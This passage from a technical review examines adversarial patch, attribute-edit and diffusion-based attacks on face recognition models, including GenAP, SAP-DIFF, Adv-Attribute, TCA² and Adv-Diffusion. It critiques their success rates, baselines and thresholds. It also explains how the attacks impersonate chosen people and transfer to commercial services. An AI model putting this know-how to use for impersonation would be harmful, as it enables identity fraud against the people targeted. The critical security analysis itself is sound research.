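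Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*. Three of the six researchers had also worked on GenAP. The team used a 3D face generator to simulate how patched faces would look under different lighting and with the head turned or tilted by up to 15 degrees. They also introduced Face3DAdv, an attack that includes these simulated changes in the optimisation and can search either pixels or a generator's codes. The comparison below combines pose and lighting changes, with ArcFace as the surrogate and faces from CelebA-HQ.

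| Patch | CosFace (%) | FaceNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, optimised over 2D changes | 5.93 | 12.98 |
| Pixels, optimised over simulated 3D changes | 8.76 | 18.58 |
| GenAP | 19.19 | 35.44 |
| Generator codes, optimised over simulated 3D changes | 24.29 | 42.15 |

Switching from pixels to a generator improved transfer much more than adding the 3D simulation did. This supports the GenAP paper's central claim under harder conditions. However, those conditions did hurt GenAP, which succeeded in only 69% of the simulated images even on ArcFace, its surrogate.

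Yang and colleagues also had five volunteers wear 3D-printed glasses. With GenAP, impersonation succeeded against CosFace in 42% of cases when the volunteers tilted their heads up and down, 54% when they turned sideways and 58% when the lighting changed. Face3DAdv reached 65 to 72%. The paper does not name the surrogate model for this test, and if it was CosFace, these figures do not measure transfer.

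Many face recognition systems also check whether the camera is looking at a live person. Yang and colleagues tested the images on a commercial service that does this. GenAP's images passed 5% of the time, compared with 86% for Face3DAdv's. They attribute the difference to depth, because patches fitted to a 3D face barely change its shape. A system with a similar check would have stopped almost all GenAP attacks, including those that fooled the recognition model.

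### SAP-DIFF: a patch from a diffusion model

*SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion instead of StyleGAN2 and a face mask instead of glasses. The attack first runs the denoising process backwards for five steps on photographs of the attacker and the target, a technique called DDIM inversion. This turns each photograph into a slightly noisy latent from which the diffusion model can reconstruct the photograph. The starting patch $p_0$ is a weighted average of the two latents, so it already contains some of the target's face.

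In each round, the diffusion model denoises the patch latent $p_m$ by one step. The algorithm decodes it, fits the result onto a 3D reconstruction of the attacker's face, and adjusts the latent to lower a weighted sum of three losses. The main one rewards similarity to the target person. A second loss keeps the latent moving from the attacker's face towards the target's, as the diffusion model's encoder $E$ represents them:

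$$L_{dir} = 1 - \cos\big(p_m - p_0,\ E(x_t) - E(x)\big)$$

The third concerns attention, which sets how much the diffusion model uses each part of one input when processing another. Wang and colleagues compute the attention from the patch to the original face and penalise its variance. A low variance means the patch draws on all parts of the original face about equally, so no single feature of the attacker should dominate it.

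On LFW, the attack succeeded for 98% of pairs on ArcFace. Without the attention loss the rate fell to 81.8%, and without the direction loss to 54.6%. The direction loss pushes the target's features into the patch, which is similar to pasting. Wang and colleagues did not include a pasting control, so it is unclear how many pairs would have matched if the mask had simply shown the lower half of the target's face.

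They also put finished patches on 500 other faces. The new wearers matched the target person 73% of the time on ArcFace, 85.6% on CosFace and 99.2% on FaceNet. Much of the effect must therefore come from the patch itself, not from its fit to one attacker's face. These results show transfer between wearers, not between recognition models.

### Why SAP-DIFF's high success rates are not transfer rates

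Wang and colleagues present SAP-DIFF as a black-box attack that needs only the embeddings the target model returns, and they report averages of 11 to 54 queries per success. But their published algorithm updates the patch with the gradient of the total loss, which includes the target model's similarity score, and computing that gradient exactly requires the model's parameters. An attacker could estimate the gradient from queries, but the paper doesn't describe this step, and a few dozen queries would give a poor estimate for a latent with thousands of numbers.

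In either case, the attack optimises against the model it is tested on, but the paper compares the attack's rates with GenAP's transfer rates. The table adds GenAP's results on its own surrogate, again for CelebA-HQ and using the better of GenAP's two versions.

| Target model | GenAP, computed on another model (%) | GenAP, computed on the target (%) | SAP-DIFF, computed on the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
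| ArcFace | 65.75 | 100.00 | 96.40 |
| CosFace | 58.25 | 100.00 | 97.60 |
| FaceNet | 53.25 | 96.50 | 96.40 |

If SAP-DIFF had access to the gradient, the middle column is the fairer comparison, and SAP-DIFF has no advantage there. The comparison with Face3DAdv has a different problem, which is that Wang and colleagues took Face3DAdv's figures from the simulated tests with tilted heads.

### Commercial services

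In the SAP-DIFF paper, the only evidence of transfer between models comes from commercial services. Patches computed on FaceNet alone impersonated the target 3.5% of the time on Face++, 0% on Aliyun and 6% on iFLYTEK. Wang and colleagues then averaged the similarity loss over FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace.

| Surrogates | Face++ (%) | Aliyun (%) | iFLYTEK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 3.5 | 0 | 6.0 |
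| FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace | 75.5 | 5.5 | 19.5 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the attack's success on Face++ rose so much because Face++'s architecture resembles one of the three surrogates, but this is a guess because the architecture is secret. The ensemble also made two changes at once, adding more surrogates and better ones. FaceNet was the worst surrogate in the GenAP tests, where switching from FaceNet to ArcFace alone raised success on Face++ from 12.5% to 34.25%. Testing SAP-DIFF on ArcFace alone would show how much of the rise to 75.5% depended on using an ensemble.

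The results on Aliyun and iFLYTEK suggest that findings from Face++ may not hold for other services. GenAP's rate on Aliyun was also about half its rate on Face++ when ArcFace was the surrogate. The services may have changed between the two studies, and neither paper reports how often unaltered pairs matched. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of methods for hiding a person's identity from recognition systems, still describes transfer to unknown commercial systems as a central challenge.

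Wang and colleagues did not test SAP-DIFF physically, although they suggest that an attacker could print the masks and wear them. The method also requires a separate optimisation for each new pair of people. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) removes this step by training a network that produces a patch for any source and target in one pass. It also makes its changes in a diffusion model's latent space.

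### Both methods cover identity-sensitive features

The experiments with GenAP and SAP-DIFF don't test whether attacks can work through identity-insensitive regions. Xiao and colleagues describe GenAP's main mask as an eyeglass frame, but Wang and colleagues say its patches cover the eyes and eyebrows. The success of the pasting control suggests that this region holds a good deal of identity information. The respirator in the GenAP tests and the mask in SAP-DIFF cover the lower face, including the nose and mouth.

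The Face3DAdv study offers a partial comparison between regions. Yang and colleagues applied the attack to a hat and a respirator, using CosFace as the surrogate, and simulated heads tilting up and down.

| Region | CosFace, white-box (%) | ArcFace (%) | FaceNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 75.29 | 11.13 | 9.45 |
| Respirator | 89.58 | 36.26 | 30.65 |

The hat did only moderately worse on the surrogate but about three times worse on the unseen models. This is evidence against the idea that alterations outside the central features transfer better because they avoid the features one model relies on. Yang and colleagues attribute the hat's weaker results to its being less prominent in the face image. The two regions also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of location.

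## Editing facial attributes in StyleGAN: Adv-Attribute

A patch adds a visible object to the face, whereas an attribute edit should look like an ordinary photograph of the same person, for example with a smile or different hair. While GenAP discards the StyleGAN2 output outside the mask, an attribute attack keeps the whole generated face, so the face has to still look like the original person even though the recognition model matches it to a chosen one.

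### SemanticAdv: one attribute at a time

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, built an early attack of this kind on StarGAN, a network that adds or removes a named attribute in a photograph. They chose 17 attributes that they considered identity-preserving, mostly expressions and hair colours. StarGAN's encoder turns a photograph and a list of attributes into feature maps, which its decoder turns back into an image. The attack computes the maps $F$ for the original attributes and $F_{new}$ for a list with one attribute changed, then mixes them:

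$$x' = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\beta \odot F + (1-\beta) \odot F_{new}\big)$$

Here $\beta$ contains a weight between 0 and 1 for each value in the feature maps. The attack adjusts these weights to bring the image's embedding closer to the target person's, while penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring weights.

Changing the attribute alone almost never impersonates the target. At a FAR of 0.001, none of the 17 plain edits succeeded for more than 0.31% of pairs on any of four ResNet models. Optimising a single weight for the whole edit did no better, but optimising separate weights succeeded every time on the model under attack. The optimised mixture therefore misleads the model, while the new hair colour or expression limits what the attack can change.

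When Qiu and colleagues tightened the FAR to 0.0001, attributes that affect colour or the whole skin worked better than local shapes such as an open mouth. They conclude that the models are more robust to local shape changes. But changing skin colour also alters more of the image, so those attacks may have worked better because they had more values to adjust.

Transfer depended heavily on how far the attack went beyond the surrogate's threshold. The optimisation stops once the distance to the target reaches a set value. When Qiu and colleagues computed and tested the attack at the same FAR of 0.001, it succeeded on unseen models for only 2 to 24% of pairs. When both FARs were 0.0001, it almost never transferred. Success rose sharply when they computed the attack at 0.0001 but tested it at 0.001, which left a wide margin. The table gives these results for a ResNet-101 surrogate trained with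 a softmax loss. C&W is a standard pixel-noise attack.

| Attack | ResNet-50, softmax loss (%) | ResNet-50, cosine loss (%) | ResNet-101, cosine loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W noise | 53.0 | 57.9 | 61.7 |
| Attribute edit, then C&W noise | 61.5 | 57.0 | 69.5 |
| SemanticAdv | 86.2 | 83.7 | 88.8 |

Editing an attribute and then adding noise helped little. Making the adversarial change through the generator's features helped much more, as it did for GenAP's patches. On Face++, SemanticAdv succeeded for 67.7% of pairs at a FAR of 0.001, compared with 56.1% for noise with momentum and input diversity. On Aliyun, the rates were 36.5% and 30%.

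### How Adv-Attribute works

Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, moved the edit into StyleGAN's latent space and combined several attributes. An attribute vector is a direction in that space along which one property of the face changes, such as how much the person smiles. They used five: smiling, eyeglasses, moustache, blurriness and pale skin. If $m$ is the latent code of the source photograph, the altered image is

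$$x' = G\Big(m + \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i + n_i)\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for attribute $i$ and $n_i$ is learned noise, which bends the edit towards the target person.

A separate small network generates the noise for each attribute. Its input is the difference between the source's and target's feature maps in a middle layer of the recognition model, so the noise depends on how the two people differ.

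At each step, the algorithm updates only one of these networks. For every attribute, it compares the attack loss, which is one minus the similarity to the target, with and without that edit:

$$\text{gain}_i = L_{adv}(\text{without } i) - L_{adv}(\text{with } i)$$

Adv-Attribute selects the attribute whose edit would raise the loss most. If removing the glasses would raise the loss from 0.70 to 0.78 and removing the smile would raise it only to 0.72, the algorithm updates the noise for the glasses. Different faces therefore get different mixtures of edits. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) applies a similar idea to StarGAN, predicting the most significant attributes for each photograph and changing them first.

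A second loss keeps the edit inconspicuous. With $v_i = z_i + n_i$, it is

$$L_{stealth} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha_1\big(1-\cos(z_i, v_i)\big) + \alpha_2\|v_i\|\Big]$$

The first term keeps each edit roughly aligned with the direction of its attribute, and the second keeps the edit small. The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the two terms.

The two losses often conflict, because a larger edit usually misleads the model more. Instead of fixing their relative weight in advance, Jia and colleagues recompute it at every step from the gradients $g_{stealth}$ and $g_{adv}$:

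$$\min_{\omega}\ \big\|\omega\, g_{stealth} + (1-\omega)\, g_{adv}\big\|^2$$

Adv-Attribute also sets a minimum weight for each loss. If the attack gradient is three times as long as the stealth gradient and perpendicular to it, the formula gives the attack loss a weight of 0.1 and the stealth loss 0.9, provided the minimum weights allow it. The smaller weight keeps the loss with the larger gradient from dominating the update. When the weighted gradients cancel out, no small step can improve both losses at once, a condition called Pareto stationarity.

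### Results on ordinary models

Jia and colleagues paired 100 source photographs with 10 target people, for 1,000 pairs per dataset. They computed each attack on two of three models and tested it on the third, using the inherited thresholds for a false acceptance rate of 0.01. The table gives impersonation rates on FFHQ. AdvFace uses a GAN to add subtle changes to prominent parts of the face.

| Attack | IR152 (%) | MobileFace (%) | FaceNet (%) |
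|---|---|---|---|
| MIM noise | 21.0 | 11.9 | 3.4 |
| C&W noise | 16.3 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Hat sticker (AdvHat) | 13.6 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| GenAP | 12.0 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| Adv-Makeup | 15.1 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| AdvFace | 33.0 | 26.0 | 13.2 |
| SemanticAdv | 8.5 | 13.9 | 5.8 |
| Adv-Attribute without attribute selection | 44.1 | 49.1 | 30.7 |
| Adv-Attribute without loss balancing | 45.5 | 49.1 | 31.3 |
| Adv-Attribute | 46.3 | 49.9 | 31.9 |

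On CelebA-HQ, Adv-Attribute reached 44.3%, 50.2% and 31.8%. Its lead over the other attacks is large, but the two techniques that distinguish it contribute little. Removing attribute selection lowered the results by 0.8 to 2.2 points on FFHQ and by up to 3.8 on CelebA-HQ, while removing the loss balancing lowered them by at most 1.6 points on either dataset. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

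Most of the advantage must therefore come from the parts that both reduced versions keep, such as StyleGAN and the learned noise. Jia and colleagues did not test the attribute vectors and the noise separately, so it is unclear whether the attributes help the attack or only make its result look more natural.

The noise baselines are also surprisingly weak. Jia and colleagues let them change each pixel by up to 0.3, or about 76 out of 255 if their pixel values run from 0 to 1. Most noise studies allow 8 or 10, and noise this strong would normally transfer better.

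### Models trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked images to a model's training data so that the model learns to recognize them correctly. These images usually contain pixel noise, so the training may offer little protection against a latent edit. Jia and colleagues tested this on two face models adversarially trained with PGD-AT and TRADES. On FFHQ, Adv-Attribute impersonated the target for 57 to 62% of pairs on PGD-AT and about 34% on TRADES, depending on the surrogates. The best rates for any other attack were 37% and 24%. On CelebA-HQ the lead was smaller, and AdvFace beat Adv-Attribute on PGD-AT with one pair of surrogates (53.6% against 53.3%).

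Oddly, Adv-Attribute succeeded more often against PGD-AT, a model built to resist attacks, than against any of the ordinary models. A one-step noise attack also did better against PGD-AT, succeeding 20% of the time, compared with less than 4% against the ordinary models with FFHQ. Unaltered image pairs may therefore match unusually often at the PGD-AT threshold, but Jia and colleagues do not report how often they match.

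Qiu and colleagues had earlier trained a hardened model to tell ten people apart. It correctly classified 86.7% of unaltered photographs, 46.7% of those with pixel noise and 10% of those altered by SemanticAdv, the last being the rate expected from guessing. The test set probably had only 30 images, because every reported accuracy corresponds to a whole number of images out of 30. Both experiments suggest that training against pixel noise does not protect against changes made through a generator. Training on latent edits, which later StyleGAN attacks such as BoundStyle also make, may protect better.

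### TCA²: edits described in words

*Transferable Adversarial Face Attack with Text Controlled Attribute* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) replaced the fixed list of attributes with a written description, such as "a female face with red lipstick". In its attack, TCA², a trained network combines the source photograph's StyleGAN2 code, a CLIP embedding of the text, and the recognition model's classification scores for the target person into a new code, from which StyleGAN2 generates the altered face. The training objective rewards similarity to the target person and agreement with the text. It also penalises visible differences from the source, measured by LPIPS, which compares images using features extracted by a neural network.

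To improve transfer, Li and colleagues randomly resize and pad the target's photograph. They also use meta-learning. At each step, the algorithm randomly sets aside one surrogate to stand in for the unseen model, measures the attack loss on it, and updates the network using the losses from all the surrogates. Because the stand-in keeps changing, training should favour edits that work on every surrogate.

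They tested TCA² on 1,000 source photographs and five targets from each of two datasets, with three surrogates and one unseen model. The table gives results for CelebA-Identity, a subset of CelebA-HQ, at a FAR of 0.01.

| Image | MobileFace (%) | IRSE50 (%) | IR152 (%) | FaceNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| StyleGAN2 reconstruction, no attack | 13.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
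| MIM noise | 59.9 | 70.4 | 39.0 | 34.9 |
| Adv-Attribute | 45.6 | 56.8 | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| Adv-Diffusion | 72.3 | 80.1 | 52.9 | 36.1 |
| TCA² | 73.1 | 78.4 | 53.7 | 42.3 |

The reconstruction row, a useful control that the Adv-Attribute paper lacks, shows that passing a photograph through StyleGAN2 does not in itself cause impersonation. TCA² clearly beats Adv-Attribute, but its lead over Adv-Diffusion is substantial only on FaceNet. The pattern was similar on KID-F, a set of photographs of Korean female singers, where Adv-Diffusion again beat TCA² on IRSE50.

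In these tests, MIM noise beat Adv-Attribute on all four models, and on two of the four with KID-F, although it had done far worse in the tests by Jia and colleagues. The number of surrogates and the noise settings may explain the reversal, but latent edits evidently do not always transfer better than noise. A later comparison by Ahmadieh and Karimian also supports this, listing averages across four models and two datasets of 60.8% for TCA² and 69.6% for P3-Mask, a newer noise attack.

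### Did the earlier attacks overfit?

Li and colleagues argue that SemanticAdv, Adv-Attribute and Adv-Diffusion transfer poorly because each optimises its images on a single model and overfits to it. This is plausible for SemanticAdv, whose attacks each used one surrogate and did far worse on unseen models when the FAR stayed at 0.001. But much of the gap closed when Qiu and colleagues left a wider margin on the same surrogate, so part of the problem was that the optimisation stopped too early.

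The criticism that Adv-Attribute overfits to a single surrogate model is mistaken, because Jia and colleagues used two surrogates in every test. The attack could still overfit to both, but showing this would require comparing its success on the surrogates with its success on the unseen model. Neither paper's main results include success on the surrogates, so the lower transfer rates could equally mean that Adv-Attribute is a weaker attack on every model.

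TCA²'s higher scores in the main paper don't isolate the effect of meta-learning either, because TCA² also differs from Adv-Attribute in its generator, losses and use of text. Li and colleagues leave their ablation of transfer to the supplement. They also fine-tuned all four recognition models on the two test datasets. This shared training data probably makes the models more alike, which would help every attack transfer.

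### Attributes as subspheres

In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) propose a geometric account of how facial attributes relate to identity. Embeddings of length one lie on a high-dimensional sphere. A subsphere is the part of that sphere lying in a flat slice through its centre, like the equator on a globe. Kim and colleagues conjecture that for an attribute such as sex or race, the sphere contains a subsphere on which nearly every point corresponds to a face with that attribute.

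If so, a face with the attribute exists fairly close to almost any person's embedding. Let $u$ be a random direction in $d$ dimensions and $v$ the nearest point on a subsphere from a $k$-dimensional slice. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(u,v)\big] = \frac{k}{d}$$

The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average, and the slice keeps $k$ of them. With $d = 512$ and $k = 100$, the typical similarity is about $\sqrt{k/d} = \sqrt{100/512} \approx 0.44$, which is above the 0.34 that Kim and colleagues give as a high threshold for common models. A generated woman's face could therefore match a particular man. The formula holds for any slice of that size, so the choice of attribute changes how the matching face looks without changing how close the match is.

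Kim and colleagues looked for such subspheres by collecting embeddings of people with the same attribute and extracting the main directions of variation. They then generated faces from mixtures of these directions, using a network that reconstructs faces from embeddings. The faces generally kept the shared attribute when it was sex, race, glasses or baldness, but less reliably when it was age or hats. They suggest that recognition models learn to ignore age because it does not define identity, though they note that the training data contain few children. The evidence is mainly example images, and the reconstruction network may favour certain kinds of face.

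### Why naive transfer often fails

Kim and colleagues used this geometry to generate faces that look different from a target person but still match that person. They computed the faces on one model and tested them on another without any queries, and the results depended strongly on the dataset. With one reconstruction network, the success rate on an unseen vision transformer was 68 to 99% for LFW targets and 38 to 67% for targets from FairFace, a dataset with a more even mix of races. On Amazon's commercial service, faces of the opposite sex from the target succeeded for 24 to 48% of LFW targets but almost none from FairFace.

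Ordinary pixel noise had the same problem. With the larger of two noise limits, a dodging attack succeeded on its surrogate model for 99.8% of images from either dataset. On another model, it worked for 87.6% of LFW images but only 5.3% of FairFace images. Kim and colleagues attribute this gap to training data in which more than three quarters of the faces are white. Different models may then represent other faces less similarly, so attacks on those faces would transfer less well between models.

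High transfer rates on celebrity photographs may therefore not hold for other populations. TCA²'s results on KID-F were close to those on CelebA-Identity, but this doesn't contradict the point, because Li and colleagues had already fine-tuned all the models on KID-F faces.

### Does the edited face still look like the same person?

Changing the expression, hair or glasses in a photograph can make a person harder for humans to recognise, even though people change these things in everyday life. In the memory test by Toseeb and colleagues, adding or removing hair between viewings made unfamiliar faces much harder to recognise. Ageing a face can change its shape as well as its skin, so a stranger may not recognise the aged face even if it is a plausible older version of the same person.

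The attack also changes more than the named attribute. Adding a smile may slightly alter the nose or jaw if this raises the similarity to the target. In Adv-Attribute, the stealth loss limits how far the latent code moves, but a small move could still change a feature that people use to identify someone. If the edited face really looks like the target person, it is hard to count the match as a recognition error.

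None of the experiments directly measured whether the altered face still looked like the same person. Qiu and colleagues showed 77 participants an original photograph and an altered one for two seconds, then asked which looked more reasonable. Participants chose SemanticAdv's image in 39.1% of trials and the C&W image in 30.3%, where 50% would mean no preference. SemanticAdv's share rose to 45.4% with a smaller margin on the surrogate, so the larger-margin images, which transferred best, looked less natural. A convincing photograph of a stranger could score just as well, because participants didn't judge whether the two images showed the same person.

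Jia and colleagues state that StyleGAN's attribute edits do not change identity, but they report only FID and average squared pixel error. Li and colleagues rely on FID, PSNR and SSIM. Kim and colleagues aim for a different appearance and use a classifier to check that the generated face has the intended attribute.

Researchers could ask viewers which person the altered face shows, using an attribute edit without the attack as a control to separate the attack's effect from that of the new smile or hair.

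## Diffusion edits around the face and across the whole image: Adv-Diffusion and DiffAttack

An attacker who edits a StyleGAN code has no direct way to confine the change to one part of the image. A diffusion model's latent keeps the image's layout, so an attacker can try to change the hair and background while leaving the eyes, nose and mouth alone. Adv-Diffusion (Liu et al., AAAI 2024) is the most direct test of this idea so far.

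### How Adv-Diffusion edits the surroundings

The attack begins with a parsing network, which sorts the pixels of a photograph into 19 classes such as skin, hair and background. Liu and colleagues use these classes to build a mask $M$ that is 1 in the identity-insensitive region, which includes hair, accessories and background, and 0 over the central face.

They then use a version of Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of a picture so that it fits the rest. In this case the missing part is everything around the central face. The encoder $E$ turns the remaining part into a condition:

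$$c = E(x \odot (1-M))$$

The attack also encodes the whole photograph and adds noise to its latent, up to a chosen step $T$. At every denoising step, the network receives both the noisy latent and $c$, which provides noise-free information about how the central face should look.

The adversarial part comes between the denoising steps. The algorithm decodes its estimate of the clean latent, $\hat z_0$, and moves the latent in the direction that raises the surrogates' similarity scores between the decoded image and a photograph $x_{\text{target}}$ of the person to impersonate:

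$$z'_{t-1} = z_{t-1} + s\,\Sigma_t\,\nabla_{\hat z_0} \cos\big(f(D(\hat z_0)),\ f(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

The constant $s$, normally 300, sets the overall strength. $\Sigma_t$ measures the random noise that the diffusion model adds at step $t$. It shrinks as denoising proceeds, so the adversarial push shrinks too, which Liu and colleagues call adaptive strength. The model has many steps left to turn an early push into plausible hair or scenery, but a strong push near the end would remain visible as an artefact.

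The attack requires no training because it uses an existing parsing network, diffusion model and surrogates. It can fail on complicated hairstyles, which both the parsing network and the diffusion model handle poorly. In one failed example, the generated hair looks unnatural.

### Why the region limit is soft

Liu and colleagues describe the changes as surrounding the identity-sensitive region, but their published algorithm does not enforce this. A strict limit would need one of two extra operations. The algorithm could multiply each gradient by the mask, so that only the surroundings of the latent move. Or it could paste the original central face back into the finished image:

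$$x' = M \odot D(z_0) + (1-M) \odot x$$

The published algorithm does neither. The gradient acts on the whole latent, including the part that holds the eyes, nose and mouth. Only the condition $c$ protects that part, because the diffusion model conditioned on it tends to pull the part back towards the original at the next step. The final image reflects both the gradient and this correction.

The central face could therefore change slightly in every attacked image, and recognition models are especially sensitive to changes there. Liu and colleagues don't report how much of the total change falls inside the central region. Their results show what an attack can do when the generator discourages changes to the centre but doesn't prevent them.

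### Results, and pairs that matched without any attack

The table gives results for CelebA-HQ at $T = 50$. Each column of success rates covers the usual 1,000 pairs, with the other three models as surrogates. The last column, measured by Parlayıcı and colleagues, shows how often the inherited thresholds accept two different people as a match when the models receive whole CelebA-HQ photographs.

| Target model | Adv-Diffusion (%) | MIM noise (%) | Unaltered pairs (%) | Real FAR on whole photographs (%) |
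|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 53.33 | 44.81 | 4.72 | 4.49 |
| IRSE50 | 84.11 | 77.05 | 5.40 | 4.58 |
| FaceNet | 36.84 | 27.81 | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| MobileFace | 73.02 | 65.30 | 14.84 | 8.87 |

The loose thresholds explain nearly all the matches among unaltered pairs on IR152 and IRSE50, but only about 9 of the 15 percentage points on MobileFace. A single target person who resembles many others could explain the rest, if that person matched 39% of the source photographs and the other four targets matched at the expected 8.9%.

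Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a target, though, because other papers report similar figures. *Adv-CPG* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reports that 13.27% of unaltered CelebA-HQ pairs matched on MobileFace. Its attack generates new portraits of a person from a photograph and a text prompt. Ahmadieh and Karimian give 13.60%. If each team had drawn five new people, the rates should have scattered around 8.9%. The teams may have reused the same target photographs, or prepared their images in a way that raises the rate further.

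These base rates account for only part of Adv-Diffusion's success. Even if every pair that matched beforehand still matched afterwards, the attack turned 68% of the remaining MobileFace pairs into matches, and 51% of those on IR152. The low thresholds are a bigger problem. To hold the FAR at 1% on whole CelebA-HQ photographs, MobileFace would need a threshold of 0.438 instead of 0.302, and IR152 would need 0.235 instead of 0.167. FaceNet's would rise only from 0.409 to 0.438, so its result is probably the least inflated. Parlayıcı and colleagues read Adv-Diffusion's code but did not rescore its images at the corrected thresholds.

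Adv-Diffusion beat MIM by 7 to 9 points on CelebA-HQ. On FFHQ it led by 9.2 points on IR152 and 7.7 on FaceNet, but by only 1.9 on IRSE50 and 1.4 on MobileFace, and those two small leads could be due to chance. MIM was also a fairly weak noise baseline. It took 10 steps, limited pixel changes to 8 out of 255, and did not use input diversity, a technique that greatly improved transfer in Zhong and Deng's experiments.

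### Baselines copied from another protocol

Liu and colleagues ran the noise attacks and AMT-GAN themselves, but took the figures for the hat sticker, GenAP and Adv-Attribute from earlier work. Those figures match the ones Jia and colleagues published with Adv-Attribute, whose tests used two surrogates and ten target people instead of the three surrogates and five target people that Liu and colleagues used.

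The mismatch shows in the MobileFace results on CelebA-HQ. The hat sticker's copied success rate is 8.4%, but 14.84% of Liu and colleagues' own pairs matched with no attack, so even a useless attack on those pairs should have scored about 15%.

Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison with Adv-Attribute while developing TCA², using three surrogates for both attacks. Adv-Diffusion still beat Adv-Attribute on all four models for CelebA-HQ faces, by 5 to 27 points. Its lead over Adv-Attribute therefore seems real, but we can't be as confident about its lead over the hat sticker and GenAP. Those two attacks also change only a small part of the image, which is a harder problem.

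### Removing the mask

Liu and colleagues tested what the mask contributes by removing it and attacking CelebA-HQ photographs again, with IR152 as the unseen model. In a separate test, they kept the mask but removed the adaptive strength.

| Version | ASR on IR152 (%) | FID (lower is better) | PSNR (dB, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 53.43 | 15.34 | 22.01 |
| Without the mask | 59.11 | 55.23 | 13.22 |
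| Without adaptive strength | 71.11 | 62.37 | 12.62 |

Protecting the central face lowered the attack's success rate by 5.7 points, or about a tenth, but kept the images much closer to the originals. Without the mask, PSNR fell by an amount equivalent to a 7.6-fold increase in the average squared pixel error. The true increase may be larger, because the paper's main comparison gives the complete method a higher PSNR, 29.01, in what appears to be the same setting.

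This is the best evidence that an attack can transfer to an unseen model without freely redrawing the eyes, nose and mouth. However, the masked version did not transfer better than the unmasked one, so any generality gained by avoiding these features did not outweigh the loss of strength.

The ablation can't show whether a larger share of the edits' effect transfers from the surrogates to IR152 when the mask is used, because Liu and colleagues don't report success rates or similarities on the surrogates. For example, if the mask lowered the gain in similarity by 30% on the surrogates but only 10% on IR152, a larger share of the effect would have transferred even though the final success rate fell. The published figures fit the opposite pattern equally well.

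It is also unclear how much of the 53.43% comes from the surroundings, because the soft region limit allows some edits to the central face. One control would be to paste the original central face into each finished image and measure the similarity again. Pasting the edited centre into the original photograph would measure the centre's effect. If the first composite still matched the target and the second did not, the match would come from the hair and background.

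Liu and colleagues do not specify what the diffusion model receives in place of the masked condition. An inpainting model without the input it was trained to use may produce poor images even when there is no attack. Some of the loss of image quality attributed to editing the centre may therefore come from the changed input. A run with neither the mask nor the attack would separate the two effects.

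The last row of the table shows that removing the adaptive strength damaged the images about as much as removing the mask, but raised the success rate by 17.7 points instead of 5.7. An attacker willing to accept that much visible damage would have gained more from a stronger perturbation than from editing the central face.

### Edits that a face crop would discard

An attack that edits the area around the face depends on that area reaching the recognition model. According to Parlayıcı and colleagues, Adv-Diffusion's code loads each photograph at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the whole image to the model's input size, without detecting or aligning the face. In their FFHQ tests, the standard aligned crop covered only 60.7% of the photograph. A system that aligns faces would discard the remaining 39%, including most of the background and some of the hair, before recognition.

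How much this would weaken Adv-Diffusion depends on which of its changes fool the recognition model. Make-up attacks, which change the face itself, lost little effectiveness when Parlayıcı and colleagues switched to aligned crops with correct thresholds. An attack that relies on changes to the background should lose more. If Adv-Diffusion lost little, that would suggest that its changes to the face and nearby hair account for most of its success. The test would measure both how well the attack works in practice and how much it relies on identity-insensitive regions.

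### How much noise to add

The step $T$ sets how much of the photograph the noise erases before denoising begins. Under Stable Diffusion's default schedule, the latent at $T = 50$ is the photograph's latent weighted by about 0.98, plus noise weighted by 0.22. At $T = 1000$, the photograph's weight falls to about 0.07, so the model has to regenerate nearly everything that the condition doesn't describe.

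Moving from 50 to 1,000 raised the success rate by an average of 6 percentage points on both datasets. The rate for FaceNet rose the most, from 36.84% to 46.63% on CelebA-HQ and from 32.21% to 40.41% on FFHQ. The hair, ears and headwear visibly changed shape, while the central face changed less.

On IR152, the extra noise raised success on CelebA-HQ from 53.33% to 56.71%, so more freedom in the surroundings recovered over half of the success lost to the mask. But image quality also fell here, with FID on FFHQ worsening from 18.10 to 45.51 and PSNR dropping from 27.54 to 14.40. PSNR penalises a new hairstyle even if it looks natural, so the worse FID is stronger evidence of lower quality.

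At $T = 50$, Adv-Diffusion's advantage in image quality over noise-based attacks also depends on the measure. On CelebA-HQ, its FID was 15.51, compared with 79.42 for MIM, but the two had nearly the same PSNR and SSIM. On FFHQ, MIM had the higher PSNR, 30.78 against 27.54. The diffusion edits look more like real photographs, but they change the pixels as much or more.

### Commercial services and human viewers

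Liu and colleagues also sent CelebA-HQ images to Face++ and Aliyun, and compared attacks by the services' average confidence that the altered images showed the target person. Adv-Diffusion scored highest on Face++ but was only competitive on Aliyun. The paper plots the averages but doesn't give success rates, so it's unclear how many images crossed the threshold for a match. Aliyun was also the harder service for GenAP and SAP-DIFF.

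In the Adv-Diffusion paper's study with 27 viewers, Adv-Diffusion won 65.6% of the votes, compared with 22.6% for MIM noise and 11.8% for AMT-GAN. Viewers clearly preferred the diffusion edits to visible noise or transferred make-up, which supports the FID scores. But all three options were altered images, so the study doesn't show whether viewers would notice an Adv-Diffusion image among ordinary photographs.

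### Adv-TGD: the same question from inside the face

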